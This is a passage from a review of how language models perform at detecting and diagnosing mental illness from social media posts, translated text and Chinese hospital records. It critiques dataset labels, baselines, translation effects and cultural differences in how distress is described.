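With those labels, scores seem to level off at around 70%. Haque and colleagues trained their networks for this task on the English originals and got 73% at best. GPT-4.1, with no such training and in Chinese, got 69.53%. When the task was to tell r/SuicideWatch posts from those on r/CasualConversation, a forum for small talk, three of the team's four networks scored 92% or 93%. The low ceiling therefore has little to do with how hard suicidal posts are to recognise in general. High scores for "detecting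 suicidality" often come from easy comparisons like this one.

### A depression test without depression labels

The "depression" column is harder to interpret. For *Dreaddit*, Turcan and McKeown (2019) collected 187,444 posts from ten Reddit forums on abuse, anxiety, PTSD, money and relationships. They cut some of the posts into five-sentence passages and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label 4,000 of these passages. Xu and colleagues incorrectly write that crowdworkers labelled all the posts. At least five workers judged whether the writer of each passage was expressing stress and felt negatively about it, answering "Stress", "Not Stress" or "Can't Tell". After discarding unclear cases, Turcan and McKeown had 3,553 labelled passages, 52.3% of them stressful.

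Nobody was asked about depression, and none of the ten forums is about it. The workers often disagreed even about stress. They all agreed on 39% of the passages, and on another 32% no more than three in five agreed. Their kappa was 0.47, which indicates moderate agreement.

Xu and colleagues describe their 1,151 posts as 64 labelled "stress", 503 labelled "anxiety" and 584 labelled "PTSD". No worker could have given the last two labels. All three labels match the names of forums, r/stress, r/anxiety and r/ptsd, which supplied 78, 650 and 711 of the labelled passages, so they are almost certainly forum names. The posts again look like the training portion of the public files, since 1,151 is about 80% of the 1,439 passages from these forums.

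If so, the 76.98% most naturally means that Llama 4 Scout guessed the forum correctly for 886 of 1,151 passages. This reading fits Xu and colleagues' report that models confused anxiety with PTSD and fell back on "anxiety" when unsure, which would make little sense if the question had been whether the writer was depressed. It also fits the 1.5B model's score of 44.66%, which is close to the 43.70% from always answering "anxiety". On this reading, always choosing the most common forum would score 584 ÷ 1,151 = 50.74%, and every model except the smallest beat that.

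Another possibility is that the models had to answer yes or no and the program marked them against the crowd's stress label. Crowdworkers found stress in about 61% of the passages from these forums, so always answering "yes" would have matched or beaten about half of the 15 models. Under either reading, this is not a test of recognising depression, so the 77% is best left out of comparisons with other depression tests.

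Some passages show that a forum's name can be a poor substitute for a diagnosis. In the copy of Dreaddit on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, one passage from r/stress invites readers to fill in an anonymous survey. Crowd workers rightly marked it as not stressful, but labelling by forum would count it as a case of "stress". In a passage from r/ptsd, the writer has just made an emergency call and is going to hospital with someone else, shaken and scared. The passage mentions no history of trauma or lasting symptoms, so no psychiatrist could diagnose PTSD from it.

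Other passages reveal the label, because people in these forums often name their condition. Turcan and McKeown found unusually little variety of vocabulary in the anxiety and PTSD forums, which they attribute to the clinical language people there use about symptoms and treatment. Swanson, Hsu and Suzgun (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Interpreting Stress in Natural Language*, trained classifiers to tell apart three Dreaddit forums, on anxiety, requests for help and relationships. Classifiers that only counted words got 76% to 80% right, and a language model trained on mental health forums got 87%. Those three topics differ more than anxiety and PTSD do, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they show how well a classifier can do from vocabulary alone.

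The crowd's stress label is a more meaningful target, but scores on it also seem to have stopped rising. Swanson and colleagues' best classifier reached an F1 of 84% in 2022, and *StressRoBERTa* (2025), a model adapted to text written by people with depression, anxiety and PTSD, reached 81%. Many of the labels come from split votes, so scores may not be able to rise much further. *K-SENSE* (2026), which also uses Dreaddit, treats its results as proof of concept because the dataset is so small.

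Depression labels exist for what appear to be the same passages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (Hanafi et al., 2024), the forerunner of the Arabic study by Zahran and colleagues, used DepSeverity, a set of 3,553 Reddit posts. Two professional annotators graded each post as minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression, and a third settled disputes. Xu and colleagues cite only Dreaddit and give no severity grades. If they had used DepSeverity, the column would at least have matched its heading.

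### Why the models got posts wrong

Xu and colleagues found that many errors came from overlapping symptoms (for example, between anxiety and PTSD), ambiguous or metaphorical language, and missing clinical context. They did not count how often each cause occurred.

Some of these errors come from the datasets. A person with PTSD is usually anxious, and a post can describe both, but the answer key allows only one answer. Single-condition labels are common in this field. *Automated Multi-Label Annotation for Mental Health Illnesses Using Large Language Models* (2024) brings together widely used datasets, including Dreaddit, that each have labels for only one condition. The datasets also explain some of the missing context. A full Dreaddit post averages 420 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a labelled passage about 100, so the model saw roughly a quarter of what the person wrote.

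The models tended to answer "anxiety" incorrectly, which Xu and colleagues describe as defaulting to a high-frequency category. PTSD was the most common label in their sample, so this tendency cannot have come from the test. It probably came from the models' training text, where people mention anxiety far more often than PTSD. In a clinic, such a model would tend to miss less common diagnoses.

### Posts first written in Chinese

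Researchers in China have also built datasets of posts originally written in Chinese on Weibo, a platform similar to X. The earliest large one that *CAMS* (2022) lists dates from 2019 and covers 3,652 users judged to be at risk of suicide and 3,677 who were not. Its labels apply to users rather than to single posts, so a program can use everything a user has posted. Arabic researchers have built their own collections, which the next section covers along with the effects of translation.

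In *MentalGLM Series*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024) tested general-purpose models on two newer sets of posts. Both come from a "tree hole" on Weibo, a thread where people leave messages about their private troubles. SOS-HL-1K has 1,249 posts that human annotators sorted into high and low suicide risk. SocialCD-3K has 3,407 posts labelled for 12 kinds of cognitive distortion, which are habitual errors of thinking such as seeing everything as total success or total failure. A post can show several kinds.

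| Model | Suicide risk: precision | Suicide risk: recall | Suicide risk: F1 | Cognitive distortion: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 52.00% | 88.23% | 65.42% | 12.06% |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 59.37% | 81.61% | 68.71% | 18.10% |
| GLM-4-Plus, zero-shot | 51.50% | 96.77% | 67.23% | 34.24% |
| GLM-4-Plus, few-shot | 54.50% | 92.74% | 68.66% | 41.00% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 57.43% | 95.48% | 71.72% | 26.61% |
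| GPT-4, few-shot | 70.16% | 82.58% | 75.81% | 40.39% |

An F1 of 67% looks respectable until one works out the baseline. The test set has 250 posts, and the recall figures only fit if 124 of them are high-risk. A program that called every post high-risk would have a precision of 49.6%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.3%. GLM-4-Plus with no examples did hardly better, and its own figures show why:

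- high-risk posts it found: 96.77% of 124 = 120
- posts it called high-risk: 120 ÷ 51.50% = 233
- low-risk posts it called high-risk: 233 − 120 = 113, out of 126

It flagged 93% of the posts and missed only four people in danger, which is a real strength, but a moderator would still have to read nearly everything. Given a few solved examples, GPT-4 raised about 44 false alarms instead of about 88, but missed about 22 high-risk posts instead of 6. The examples may have taught it where the annotators drew the line between high and low risk, a convention that is hard to guess from a prompt without examples.

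The models had much more trouble identifying cognitive distortions. Given no examples, GPT-4 named about three and a half distortions for every one the annotators had marked, and most were wrong. Small language models trained on the dataset scored between 72% and 75%. Nearly everyone in the thread writes in despair, so detecting sadness isn't enough to sort the posts. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much stronger, so the table is better evidence of how difficult the tasks are than of what models can do today.

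Native Chinese speakers wrote and labelled the posts in SOS-HL-1K. This makes it a fairer test of Chinese language and culture than datasets translated from Reddit, but its reference standard is still an annotator's reading of a short text.

### Whether labels without an examination are good enough

Researchers test models on social media posts partly because many people with mental illness never see a psychiatrist. Zhai and colleagues argue that stigma keeps people in China from seeking help, while the same people write openly online. Haque and colleagues make a similar argument about Reddit, where anyone can open a throwaway account and describe symptoms honestly. Unlike hospital records, the posts are also plentiful, free and in everyday language. A model that understood only hospital records would be of little use to someone typing on a phone.

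Haque and colleagues imagine such a classifier as a second opinion for therapists, a first check for worried relatives, or a way for platforms to find users at risk. For platforms, an expert's judgement of each post may be a better reference standard than a clinical diagnosis, because it directly identifies which posts a trained person should read soon. Turcan and McKeown also suggest gauging public mood or tracking the effects of a disaster, where errors about individuals matter less unless they are all in the same direction.

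The objection is to the word "diagnosis". Xu and colleagues write that they compared the models' answers with "standard clinical diagnoses", and neither of their datasets contains any. Haque and colleagues are more careful: they state that their labels are not clinically verified and that their paper is not a clinical study. How far a label can support a claim about illness depends on who assigned it:

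| Dataset | Language | What the label records | Who assigned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDCNL | English | Suicide or depression forum | The writer, by choosing where to post |
| Dreaddit | English | Stress or no stress | At least five crowdworkers per passage |
| DepSeverity | English | Four grades of depression | Professional annotators |
| SOS-HL-1K | Chinese | High or low suicide risk | Expert annotators |
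| SocialCD-3K | Chinese | Twelve cognitive distortions | Expert annotators |
| SMHD | English | Nine conditions | The user, by reporting a diagnosis |

Georgetown University's *Self-Reported Mental Health Diagnoses (SMHD) dataset*, the last in the table, comes closest to large-scale clinical information, with 14,139 users who reported a diagnosis of depression and 1,331 who reported schizophrenia. It excludes all posts by these users that appeared in a mental health forum or mentioned a mental health condition. A model therefore has to find signs of illness in what people write about other topics, rather than in words like "anxiety". However, nobody can check the reported diagnoses, and people willing to announce one online may differ from those who aren't.

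Clinicians can also rate posts, as they did for the University of Maryland's *UMD Reddit Suicidality Dataset*, using a detailed rubric for suicide risk. Their ratings are better informed than a crowd's, but a clinician who sees only a post can't ask how long the low mood has lasted or whether the person has ever had a manic episode, and can't tell depression from bipolar disorder without those answers.

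Even for screening, the scores above flatter the models, because half the posts in these tests are positive cases. On a real platform very few are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are high-risk and that a model performs as GPT-4 did on SOS-HL-1K with examples, catching 83% of high-risk posts and wrongly flagging 35% of the rest:

- high-risk posts caught: 83
- false alarms: 35% of 9,900 ≈ 3,465
- precision: 83 ÷ (83 + 3,465) ≈ 2.3%

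Ordinary posts are easier to rule out than messages in a tree hole, so the actual false-alarm rate would be lower. A rate of 5% would produce 495 false alarms, and about one flagged post in seven would be high-risk. The flagged posts might be worth a moderator's time, but a flag would be no basis for telling anyone that they are ill.

Little is known about how well models' skill on posts carries over to patients, but Zhai and colleagues made one comparison. They trained their own model, MentalGLM-chat, to sort sentences in posts by the steps of a patient's thinking, from the triggering event to the reaction. Its F1 score was 80.55% on posts but 69.19% on sentences that 50 patients with mood disorders had written as a therapy exercise in a Wuhan hospital, even though the patients followed a set format that should have made their sentences easier to sort.

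## The same task in two languages, and what translation leaves out

Paired tests avoid comparing unrelated benchmarks by giving the same model the same items in both languages, with matching instructions. If the scores differ, the cause must be the language, the translation, or both.

Separating the two causes requires translating in both directions. Let E be the points a model gains by working in English, and T the points it loses by reading a translation instead of an original. Then:

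- English items translated into Arabic: English score − Arabic score = E + T
- Arabic items translated into English: Arabic score − English score = T − E

Suppose a model scores 6 points higher on English originals than on their Arabic translations, and 2 points higher on Arabic originals than on their English translations. Then T, the loss from translation, is (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4 points, and E, the model's advantage in English, is (6 − 2) ÷ 2 = 2 points, so translation would account for most of the apparent weakness in Arabic. This calculation assumes that translation does equal harm in both directions, which is rarely quite true, but a study that translates in only one direction cannot separate the two causes.

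### Eight models in English and Arabic

Zahran and colleagues translated in both directions between English and Arabic. They tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B, and two designed with Arabic in mind, Aya 32B and Jais 13B. They preferred fairly small models because they planned to train one further. For the first direction, they used Google Translate to put six English datasets of posts and messages into Arabic, along with MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The instructions were in the same language as the text. The labels in two of the datasets, SDCNL and Dreaddit, are poor evidence of illness, but this matters less here because both versions of a post carry the same label.

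Some datasets supplied two tasks, for instance one with every grade of severity and one with only yes or no. The 12 tasks and eight models gave 96 pairs of scores. A language won a pair only if its score was more than 5% higher than the other's. English won 51 pairs, Arabic won 5, and 40 were ties. Eight of the English wins came from MedMCQA, so on the posts and messages English won 43 pairs and Arabic won 5.

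The English lead was consistent but small, averaging 6% without MedMCQA. Zahran and colleagues express such leads as ratios, so a model with a balanced accuracy of 70% in English would have about 66% in Arabic. The 96 pairs are also weaker evidence than 96 independent comparisons would be, because the tasks overlap and all eight models were tested on text with the same translation errors.

The models graded severity almost equally accurately in both languages. Mean absolute error was lower in Arabic for 13 pairs, lower in English for 12, and tied for 7. However, this measure ignores whether a wrong grade is too high or too low. Depending on the prompt, 89% to 94% of the wrong grades in English were too high, compared with 87% to 93% in Arabic. Similar average errors could therefore hide a small shift towards milder ratings in Arabic.

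### Why the gap on exam questions was so large

The gap was far larger on MedMCQA than on the posts. Zahran and colleagues also used a second Arabic version of MedMCQA, made by the team that built BiMediX, a bilingual medical model. People supervised part of that translation.

| Model | English original | Arabic, Google Translate | Arabic, BiMediX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 90.2% | 58.1% | 44.3% |
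| Aya 32B | 86.1% | 58.1% | 43.6% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 84.3% | 52.8% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.9% | 65.5% | 50.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 75.6% | 30.1% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.4% | 46.9% | 34.9% |
| Mistral NeMo | 58.7% | 30.1% | 26.6% |
| Jais 13B | 51.3% | 30.8% | 26.7% |

Models scored on average 69% higher in English than on Google's Arabic version. This figure averages each model's ratio of English to Arabic scores, so the models that did worst in Arabic inflate it. Three of them scored about 30% in Arabic, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The average lead in percentage points is 28, which is still very large.

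Every model scored worse on the more carefully supervised translation than on Google's, even though poor translation had seemed the obvious problem. Zahran and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality and style of the translations. Google's version may, for example, have kept technical terms closer to their English forms, which would help a model that had learned medicine in English.

They also raise the possibility of leakage, because MedMCQA is public in English and a model that had memorised a question might not recognise it in Arabic. But a model that had never learned the Arabic names of diseases and drugs would show the same gap. The Korean licensing questions described earlier offer some support for this second explanation. A small model answered them better after translating them into English, and it is unlikely to have memorised English versions, because examiners wrote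 the questions in Korean.

The type of task probably matters too. A model can recognise despair in a post even if it misunderstands a few words, but it can get an exam question wrong by misreading one technical term.

### Arabic posts translated into English

Zahran and colleagues tested the opposite direction by translating five Arabic datasets into English while keeping the instructions in Arabic. Models scored higher on the Arabic originals in 14 pairs, higher on the English translations in 12, and tied in 14. The Arabic originals led by an average of 6.3 points. Nearly all of that lead came from yes-or-no tasks, where it was 17.3 points. T − E was positive, meaning the models lost more from the translation than they gained from English.

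GPT-4o mini, Jais and Mistral NeMo did better on the original Arabic, Llama 3 and Phi-3.5 MoE did better on the English translations, and Aya did about equally well on both.

Two features of the design weaken the result. The models had to follow Arabic instructions about English posts, and none was tested the other way, with English instructions and Arabic posts. Also, some posts in the Arabic datasets were originally written in English. CairoDep includes Reddit posts that its creators translated with Google Translate, and another dataset mixes Egyptian posts with translated English ones. For the translated posts, the test measured the effect of translating a text from English into Arabic and back.

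The study also shows that a native dataset can be badly flawed. Zahran and colleagues dropped a set of Arabic tweets about five conditions because no model reached 50%, the score expected from guessing, on any condition. On depression, the models scored between 26% and 44%. Random labelling errors would pull scores towards 50%, not far below it, so many of the yes and no labels may have been reversed.

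### Answers that the marking program cannot read

For yes-or-no tasks, Zahran and colleagues' program searched each reply for the Arabic words for "yes" and "no" and counted it as invalid if it contained both or neither. For tasks with several categories, it searched for the name of a listed disorder. Invalid replies scored zero.

The researchers wrote two versions of every instruction. One was a paragraph that told the model to answer as a psychologist. The other left out the role and put the task, the rules and the post under separate headings. On tasks with several categories, the version with headings scored 14.5 points higher. But when the researchers kept only the posts for which both versions had produced a readable answer, the paragraph version was ahead by 1.6 points. The 14.5-point gap therefore reflected how well the models followed instructions about format, and they told disorders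 apart about equally well with either prompt.

For example, if a model picks the right category for 70% of posts but gives a readable answer for only 80% of those, its score is 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%.

The formatting failures matter because hospital software would also need readable answers, but a clearer request or a second attempt would remove many of them. Scores that leave out the invalid answers may be too high, because the posts that provoke rambling replies may be the difficult ones.

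Some models were much more sensitive to the prompt's wording than others. On Arabic tasks with several categories, changing the prompt moved Llama 3's score by 34.5 points and Phi-3.5 MoE's by 4.2. On most tasks, changing the language moved Llama 3's score by less than 34.5 points. A study that uses a single prompt could easily mistake a failure caused by the prompt for a weakness in Arabic. Zahran and colleagues reduced but did not remove this risk by comparing each model's better prompt in each language. When they left invalid answers out of the reverse test, the 17.3-point lead for Arabic originals on yes-or-no tasks fell to 8.7 points.

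Solved examples helped in a similar way. When the prompt included one example per category, GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy on the tasks with several categories rose by 57.6%, and it gave invalid answers much less often. On the Arabic versions of these tasks, balanced accuracy rose by 21.4%.

### Measuring the damage from translation alone

Researchers can also keep the language constant and change only whether the text is a translation. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, took eight sets of posts about depression or suicide in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. They translated each set into English and back into its original language, then gave seven models both versions. Scores on the translated copies were almost always lower. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its F1 score was 0.94 on the original Portuguese posts and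 0.87 on the translated copies.

The size of the drops is hard to take at face value, because it is the same for every language. With no examples in the prompt, three of the models lost exactly the same amount on all eight datasets:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.06
- DeepSeek-R1 14B: 0.15
- Llama 3.2 11B: 0.18

The datasets range from about 1,000 to more than 33,000 posts, and real measurements across six languages would vary more than these figures do. Raihan and colleagues conclude that translation harms results more in Spanish and Arabic than in Portuguese, Russian and Bengali, but the figures show no such difference. Unless the pattern has an explanation, the study is weak evidence of how much translation harms results. The translation program also came from Meta's NLLB family, which Zahran and colleagues had rejected for inventing content.

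### When the answer key is also a translation

Translation can spoil the marking as well as the question. The clearest evidence comes from a study of current models in general medicine. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) took 79 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which doctors wrote marking criteria for each conversation between a user and a model. The researchers had GPT-5.5 translate the conversations and their criteria into Japanese. Japanese doctors then adapted the criteria to local medicine for a second version. The researchers used both versions to mark 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol.

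In one conversation, the user has acute chest pain. The original conversation came from Brazil, so the translated criteria required the model to give Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers earned that credit. The adapted criteria ask for Japan's number (119) instead, and 48 of the same 54 answers earned credit for it.

To isolate the effect of the criteria, Hisada and colleagues marked identical answers twice, once with each version. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed, and on 25.5% of those adapted specifically to Japan. With identical criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed, because the marking model is not perfectly consistent. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, and the average score rose by only 0.027. A translated benchmark can therefore rank models reasonably well and still mark many good answers wrong.

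Scores barely changed for the conversations about psychological support. This is encouraging for psychiatry, but the evidence is weak because the 79 conversations are spread over five kinds of request. The problem could easily arise in psychiatric questions that involve crisis lines, drug availability, or rules on compulsory treatment.

### Newer tests of psychiatric skill

Three later studies compare languages on psychiatric tasks, and their results depend heavily on the model. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) tested how accurately models judged the severity of depression in simulated people in four languages. Every model did best in English. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest overall accuracy and varied little between languages. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 98.21% in English to 67.24% in Hindi and 63.33%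 in Bengali. Its English score suggests that the simulated English speakers were easy to grade, so the test may measure the models' grasp of Hindi and Bengali more than their psychiatric judgement.

Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same social media posts in English and Chinese and asked for one of four grades of depression. To see the direction of the mistakes, they subtracted the correct grade from the model's grade:

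- signed error = model's grade − correct grade

If the correct grade is "severe" (3) and the model answers "mild" (1), the signed error is −2. Xu and Hu found more such underestimates with Chinese prompts than with English ones. In screening, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a severely depressed person look like a mild case. The Chinese posts were machine translations from English, so the study tested translation in only that direction. The translator may have caused part of the shift by softening the wording, although the researchers had another model check the translations and inspected a sample themselves.

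Native speech from real patients is a better test of language. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on transcripts of interviews with patients at high risk of developing schizophrenia. The model scored 24 symptoms from 1 (absent) to 7 on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which clinicians had also filled in. The instructions were always in English, as were most of the transcripts, but 57 transcripts were in Spanish, 39 in Korean and a few in other languages.

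| | English interviews | Interviews in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with clinicians' total, interview about psychotic symptoms | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Agreement (intraclass correlation), same interviews | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with clinicians' total, open conversation | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Agreement (intraclass correlation), open conversation | 0.42 | 0.63 |

o3-mini did about as well in other languages on the more structured interviews and better on the open conversations. It underestimated total severity in open conversations in every language, by about 10 points in English, 7 in Korean and 5 in Spanish, probably because patients did not mention symptoms that nobody had asked about.

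The Spanish and Korean interviews came from different patients, and probably from different clinicians, so an easier group of patients could hide a difference in the model's performance between the two languages. Chen and colleagues also report that more than 80% of the model's ratings were within one point of the clinician's, but this is a lenient measure. Patients' total scores averaged 38 across 24 symptoms, or about 1.6 per symptom. A program that answered "2" every time would be within one point of any rating from 1 to 3, and so would count as agreeing with the clinicians most of the time.

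### Paired tests in general medicine

General medicine has larger paired tests than psychiatry. Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English Benchmarks*, collected 2,892 case reports from Brazilian medical journals and made matching Portuguese and English versions. They removed the diagnosis and asked four models to supply it. The figures below cover the 2,135 cases scored in both languages.

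| Model | Portuguese | English | English lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 55.8% | 63.9% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.1% | 61.5% | 7.5 |
| Sabiá-4 | 43.4% | 54.1% | 10.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 40.1% | 52.3% | 12.1 |

With this many pairs, none of the leads is plausibly due to chance. The models scored higher on the English versions even though most of these were translated from Portuguese.

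The lead nearly disappeared when the models had to list several possible diagnoses, recommend examinations or plan treatment. Souza and colleagues conclude that English helps a model recall specific facts but not reason about a case. If so, a change of language might reduce accuracy less in psychiatric differential diagnosis than on exam questions. But the scoring may have been too crude to detect a gap. Another model wrote the reference list of possible diagnoses, and the tested models' F1 scores against it were only 0.20 to 0.27. Most of the cases were also outside psychiatry, and infections and tumours were the most common diseases.

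Tropical diseases such as dengue and leprosy were slightly easier than the other cases, and most models did not do clearly better on them in English. The models' training text evidently covered these diseases, so a model trained mainly on English may still have learned about a diagnosis that is common in one country.

Doctors at Nantes University Hospital took more care over translation. For *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026), two physicians translated and cross-checked 180 short French cases themselves, then marked each model's diagnosis and reasoning out of 18. Four of the five models scored higher in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points. Llama 3.1 405B had the largest gap, about 5% of the scale, and was the only model whose final diagnoses were significantly better in English. For the others, the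 difference was mainly in the reasoning, such as whether the model mentioned alternative diagnoses.

OpenAI's o3 showed no overall gap between the two languages, but its median mark was 18 out of 18 in both, so the cases may have been too easy to expose one. On the eight psychiatric cases, the four general-purpose models' median marks in the two languages were within a point of each other, but that is too few cases to support a conclusion.

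Language can also change the questions a model asks. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines*, had Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models interview simulated patients in Korean and in English. In Korean, the models asked about a wider range of symptoms and collected more of the information that diagnostic guidelines call for. In English, they kept returning to one symptom, but the diagnoses were more accurate. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, made the diagnoses from the transcripts, so some of the English advantage may come from that model rather than from the interviews.

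In most of these studies, the gap is smaller for stronger models. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, so the gaps in French or Portuguese are probably smaller today. The results for Hindi and Bengali give less reason for confidence, particularly for a clinic that can only run a small model on its own computers.

### Models trained for the local language

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to use a model trained on more text in the local language. Zahran and colleagues ranked the eight models by balanced accuracy on the Arabic tasks. Phi-3.5 MoE, a Microsoft model with no special focus on Arabic, came first, while Aya came fifth and Jais last. In the Brazilian test, Sabiá-4, a model with further training on Portuguese text, still lost more than 10 points in Portuguese, and both general-purpose reasoning models beat it.

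Hisada and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing models before and after further training on Japanese text. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model met about 17 to 18 percentage points more of the criteria specific to Japan, while the 32-billion-parameter version gained only 6 to 8 points. The largest commercial models, which did not have this training, scored highest on these criteria. Training on the local language seems to help small models most, and it doesn't make up for a lack of general ability.

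### How patients in different cultures describe distress

Patients in different cultures describe illness differently. In *An International Study of the Relation between Somatic Symptoms and Depression*, Simon, VonKorff and colleagues (1999) studied 1,146 people with major depression at general clinics in 14 countries. Overall, 69% had gone to the doctor with bodily complaints only, and the share ranged from 45% to 95% between centres. Yet only 11% denied having psychological symptoms when asked directly. The complaint a patient mentions first may therefore differ a great deal between places even when the underlying illness is similar.

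*The Cultural Shaping of Depression* (Ryder, Yang and colleagues, 2008) compared psychiatric outpatients in China with Canadians of European descent. The Chinese patients reported more bodily symptoms, both in free descriptions of their problems and in a structured interview. The Canadians reported more psychological symptoms by every method, including a questionnaire. Ryder and colleagues suggest that the Western emphasis on feelings may be more unusual than the Chinese emphasis on bodily symptoms. Most mental health text in a model's training data presumably comes from people who share the Western emphasis.

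Some expressions have no close equivalent in English. Arabic speakers may describe low mood as a tightness in the chest. Koreans use the word *hwabyeong*, "fire illness", for long-suppressed anger felt as heat and pressure in the chest. If a program translates such a phrase word for word, it can read like a heart complaint.

Neurasthenia is the best-known case of culture affecting the diagnosis itself. The American neurologist George Beard popularised the term in 1869 for exhaustion of the nervous system, with tiredness, headaches and poor sleep. It fell out of favour in the West but became one of the most common psychiatric diagnoses in China, where doctors call it *shenjing shuairuo*, "weakness of the nerves". The label presents the problem as a physical weakness, so it carries less shame than a label of mental illness.

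Arthur Kleinman (1982), an American psychiatrist and anthropologist, examined 100 patients with this diagnosis in Hunan for *Neurasthenia and Depression* and found that 87 met the American criteria for major depression. Chinese doctors may have been treating depression under another name, or the American criteria may cover only the parts of the illness that resemble depression and leave out what the patients considered most important. Kleinman warned against assuming that a category from one culture has the same meaning in another. Chinese psychiatrists have since diagnosed depression much more often.

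The American diagnostic manual dropped neurasthenia in 1980, ICD-10 kept it under the code F48.0, and ICD-11 no longer lists it as a separate disorder. A Chinese doctor using ICD-10 could correctly diagnose neurasthenia in a patient who has been exhausted and sleepless for months. A model trained mostly on American text would probably answer "depression" or "anxiety disorder" instead.

### Stigma in the patient and in the model

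Stigma affects what people are willing to tell a doctor. Research that Xu and Hu cite links mental illness in Chinese and other East Asian settings to shame, loss of face and damage to the family's reputation. To test whether a model's own judgements shift with the language, they gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 standard questionnaires on attitudes to mental illness, in both English and Chinese.

GPT-4o's answers were more stigmatising in Chinese than in English on every questionnaire. The largest difference was on a scale about the shame of seeking psychological help, where its average score was 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English. Qwen3 showed smaller differences in the same direction on all but one scale. The models were also worse at identifying stigmatising remarks in Chinese. GPT-4o identified 46.6% of them in English and 42.8% in Chinese.

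Xu and Hu interpret this as a sign that the Chinese text in the training data carries different social attitudes. They chose Chinese partly because it is well represented online, which makes a lack of training text a less likely cause. Their results fit this interpretation but don't prove it. Translation may have changed how strong some of the questionnaire's statements sound, even though they checked it by translating it back. Some of the scales also cover what most people think of the mentally ill, so a higher score on those may accurately reflect public opinion in China rather than prejudice in the model.

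This finding is a practical concern when combined with the severity ratings. Someone who plays down their distress in Chinese may get a milder rating than the same words would receive in English, so the model would further understate a problem the person had already understated.

### Which benchmarks test for culture

Few of the tests described so far cover any of this. The Chinese counsellor exams include some local knowledge, such as the Chinese cut-off for the SCL-90 symptom questionnaire, but not how patients talk. The Weibo datasets contain posts originally written in Chinese, but they are labelled for suicide risk and habits of thought, so they can't be used to test whether a model would recognise depression in someone who complains of dizziness.

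The Arabic datasets also contain native writing, but researchers gathered some of it in a way that tends to miss indirect expression. In the set with the most detailed labels, a program searched for keywords to assign tweets to the nine depression symptoms in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that follows the American criteria. A tweet about a tight chest would match none of them, so the collection would miss its writer. The interviews that Chen and colleagues used come closer to capturing how patients describe their distress, because the patients spoke their own languages at length. But the model rated the patients on a fixed list of 24 symptoms, and the researchers did not examine whether it missed local expressions. Chinese hospital records, the subject of the next section, describe local patients and give local doctors' diagnoses, but a doctor has usually rewritten the complaint in clinical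 language.

Translated English posts can't fill this gap, however good the translation. Most of the Reddit writers had already chosen a forum about depression, stress or suicide, so they already saw their trouble as psychological. A patient who goes to a clinic in Changsha about headaches and poor sleep, and who would admit to low mood only if asked, would not have written such a post.

A suitable paired test would vary the complaint instead of the language. Local psychiatrists could write two versions of each case in the same language, one in which the patient talks about sadness and one in which the patient talks about pain and exhaustion, and keep the rest of the history identical. If a model recognised depression only in the first version, a difference in language could not be the reason.

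## Diagnosis from real hospital records

Hospital records test diagnosis more realistically than exam questions or forum posts because they describe real patients whom a psychiatrist has examined. Three Chinese research teams have asked general-purpose models to name the disorder from such records, and their best models scored 72%, 56% and 60%. One of the oldest models scored the 72%, while the best score in the test that included the newest models was 60%. Most of the difference in scores comes from how each team chose its patients, set the task and marked the answers.

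### Nearly 10,000 admission notes

Sun and colleagues started with the records of 12,819 inpatients at six psychiatric centres across China, treated between July 2017 and July 2024. They dropped 2,896 records that were incomplete or had no clear diagnosis, leaving 9,923. Each model received the patient's age, sex, main complaint, history of the illness and psychiatric examination, all in Chinese as a psychiatrist had written them at admission. The team withheld later ward notes. The reference standard was the main diagnosis at discharge, which a senior physician had confirmed, so the models had to predict from the admission notes what the hospital would conclude after observing the patient for longer.

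| | GPT-4.0 | GLM-4-Plus | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 71.7% | 69.3% | 68.8% |
| Close answer | 16.3% | 17.8% | 16.1% |
| Wrong | 12.0% | 12.9% | 15.2% |

With this many patients, the margin of error on each exact-match score is only about 0.9 points. GPT-4.0's 2.4-point lead over GLM-4-Plus is larger than chance would explain, but the half-point gap between GLM-4-Plus and GPT-3.5 may be due to chance. GLM-4-Plus was the model optimised for Chinese, so it should have scored highest if language had been the main obstacle.

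Accuracy was about the same at all six centres, and Sun and colleagues infer that hospitals may not need to adapt the models locally. This is fair for specialist psychiatric hospitals, which in this study recorded the examination in a standard format, but a general hospital's notes may be much less detailed.

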